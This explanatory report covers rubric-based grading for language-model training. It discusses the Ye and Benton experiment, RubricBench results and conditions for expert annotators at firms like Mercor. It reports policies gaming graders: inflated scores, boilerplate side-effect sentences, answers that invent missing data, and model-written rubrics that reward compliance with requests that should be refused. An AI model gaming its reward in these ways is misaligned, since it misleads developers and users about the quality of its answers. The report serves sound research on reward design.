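Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment shows how much a few rubrics can achieve. A Claude model played the expert. It received ten stories, its own detailed gradings of them, and the gradings of the small model that would grade during training. It then wrote a rubric for how the small model should weigh different qualities in its score.

The researchers generated 20 rubrics this way and tested each on 800 stories that the expert had graded. They used the three that brought the small model's judgements closest to the expert's. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded about 100 new stories to check whether quality had started to fall. If it had, the researchers made new rubrics from the latest stories.

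This took about 3,000 expert gradings and recovered, at best, about a third of the possible improvement. After the first revision, further rubrics hardly improved the stories, and the small model soon gave the stories nearly the highest possible score. Ye and Benton suggest that changing the instructions becomes less effective once the policy has learned to satisfy the grader.

Most of the expert's work was choosing rubrics and checking for decline rather than writing rubrics, so a developer who budgets only for writing would underestimate the expert time needed. On the other task, planning AI safety experiments, repeatedly revising rubrics worked no better than giving the grader its original instructions. Each rubric covered a whole task. Writing a separate rubric for each story topic produced almost no improvement, so more detailed rubrics are not necessarily better.

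### Rubrics written by people and by models

If a language model could write the rubrics too, developers would need far fewer experts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. They chose difficult pairs. In some, the worse answer was at least 50% longer, better formatted or more confident. In others, an answer reached a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning, or the request had requirements the user had not stated.

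Nine experts wrote the human rubrics. For each request, two of them wrote criteria separately, and a senior reviewer combined the ones they agreed on. The experts wrote without seeing the answers, so that they could not tailor the criteria to an answer they preferred. Most rubrics had four to six criteria.

Two people then judged 100 of the pairs, using either the human rubrics or rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. Gemini judged the same pairs:

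| Who judged | With human-written rubrics | With model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

The quality of the rubric mattered more than who applied it. The model was more accurate with human-written rubrics than people were with model-written ones. Across all 1,147 pairs, seven language models were right 39% to 57% of the time without a rubric, 47% to 60% with their own rubrics, and 73% to 85% with human-written ones.

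Generating more rubrics with a model did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% as the number of model-written rubrics per request rose to 32. It reached 75% with only two criteria from a human rubric and 85% with eight.

The result is strong evidence that model-written rubrics can mislead a judge, but the 61% doesn't show how well people would do with them on ordinary answers, because the pairs were unusually deceptive and the researchers had used AI judges to help select some of them. They also didn't test people without a rubric, so we can't tell whether Gemini's rubrics made people's judgments worse or just failed to help. Newer models may write better rubrics.

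### Criteria met in letter only

One request in *RubricBench* was for a program that translates every database query from SQL into MongoDB's format. No short program can do this. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge this limitation and state which queries it could handle. The model-written rubric instead required complete coverage and particular programming tools that the user had not asked for. Under that rubric, an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query passed and an honest, partial solution failed.

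Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a precise figure. A policy trained on that rubric would learn to make up missing information.

Accuracy fell most on safety. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote its own rubrics, it picked the better answer on only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs, far below chance, compared with about 90% when it used human rubrics. One of the rubrics it wrote awarded points for carrying out every detail of a request that the model should have refused.

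A good rubric can still fail if the judge treats an essential requirement as optional. One human-written rubric required complete code that the user could paste straight into a program. The AI judge wrote that one answer lacked such code, but still chose that answer because its explanation was better. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating essential criteria from desirable ones. A developer could, for example, give zero reward to any answer that misses an essential criterion, however many others it meets.

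The policy may learn to satisfy a criterion without improving the answer in the way the expert intended. If a medical rubric gives points for mentioning side effects, the policy can add the same vague sentence about them to every answer. The expert could instead require the answer to name the side effects that matter for the particular patient, but would then have to write a new criterion for each case. Developers also need experts to read some of the highest-scoring answers without the rubric, to catch problems that its criteria don't cover.

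### From the minimum wage to $400 an hour

The 2017 estimate for Atari comparisons assumed that workers earned the US minimum wage. Much of today's recruitment is for professionals. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI developers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

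Bloomberg collected the highest rates in the table below, and PYMNTS reported them in October 2026. The other recent figures cover early December 2026 and come from two pages by the jobs board AITraining.jobs, *The AI Training Rate Card* and *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

| Work | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer | up to $400 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 |
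| Software engineer | up to $120 |
| Law, medicine and finance, by platform | $24 to $300 |
| Median of 3,262 advertised rates | $50 |
| Atari annotators, as estimated in 2017 | about $7 |

Some people earn even more, according to the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). But these are mostly advertised rates, and a high hourly rate does not guarantee many hours of work.

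Mercor began in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology companies, and switched to training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, or less than three hours' work at the median advertised rate. This fits the part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes.

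*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's blog post, cites a TIME investigation that put each major developer's spending on human-made training data at roughly $1 billion a year. This second-hand figure is the best available for a single laboratory, and it covers all such data, not only tests and rubrics.

### What the workers say

The people doing this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). One worker Dzieza interviewed, who goes by Katya, enjoyed her first project for Mercor, which involved writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. She found it interesting and well paid, and said it felt like having a real job.

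Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. On her next project, managers announced new tasks at half an hour's notice, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A later project resembled the first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find questions that the model failed, in the same amount of time. Almost every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of growing demands, shorter time limits and lower pay.

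Mercor's contractors also have to install software that monitors their computer activity. It can mark time as unproductive, and the company may deduct that time from their pay. A former television writer, whom Dzieza calls Chris, feared losing his place for being too slow, so he switched the software off while reading instructions and kept working unpaid after his time ran out. Contracts also forbid workers to name the client, even to colleagues.

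The companies say they need the monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI, which they prohibit. Their concern is reasonable, because customers are paying for human expertise. But time pressure can also encourage workers to use AI. When Mercor cut the time for a task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, one retail expert turned off the software and asked chatbots how to write a question the chatbots couldn't answer.

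Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom used false names because they feared retaliation. Their accounts show that these problems occur at several points in the industry, but not how common they are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, describes similar complaints, including low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work and unclear performance standards, but also says that workers value the flexibility. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports complaints of intrusive surveillance at Mercor, as well as praise for the work as a new kind of gig.

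These conditions affect model training as well as workers. An expert working against a timer has little time to try to break a test, and one who joins a project for two days cannot learn much from discussing difficult cases. Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project succeeded with hourly pay, regular contact and paid training. The projects Dzieza describes also paid by the hour but often lacked the regular contact and paid training.

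### Is there a shortage of experts?

Many qualified people seem willing to do this work. According to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, Mercor's network includes more than five million experts, about 30,000 of whom work in a typical week. Joining a network may involve little more than signing up, but the job market also suggests that many people would take the work. Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates that also recruits AI trainers, found in August 2025 that job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen by 26%. Employers also don't usually cut pay in the middle of a project if they are short of workers.

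Money doesn't appear to be the main limit for the largest developers either. At $100 an hour, $1 billion a year buys 10 million hours. If we assume that writing and reviewing a problem takes five hours, that would pay for 2 million problems a year, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero used. Developers also spend money on other kinds of human data, but even a tenth of that budget would pay for about as many problems as that model used.

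Experts have covered only a small part of the work people do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares public AI tests with an official list of 18,797 tasks in American jobs and finds that the tests cover 924, or about 5%. Only 12 of 89 healthcare occupations have a task with at least five test questions. Mercor sells expert-written tests, so it has an interest in showing how much remains to be done. Its map also leaves out the private tests that laboratories buy, so the real gap is probably smaller.

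Hiring more professionals doesn't solve every shortage, because the most useful writers can both find a problem that the best models fail on and answer it correctly. One worker trying to defeat models with requests for stock-management software told Dzieza that it sounded easy but was really hard. As models improve, these problems take longer to find and fewer people can verify them. Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is, as the three psychiatrists did, and hiring more of them doesn't settle which criteria to use.

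The high rates for some specialists fit this kind of shortage, but they may only match what lawyers and physicists can earn elsewhere. A better test would be to train the same model on increasing numbers of problems written by ordinary professionals and by leading specialists, and see where the gains from each group level off. If another thousand problems from ordinary professionals still produced clear gains, the developer could buy more of them. If only the specialists' problems helped, the developer would be limited by how much time a much smaller group of people had.
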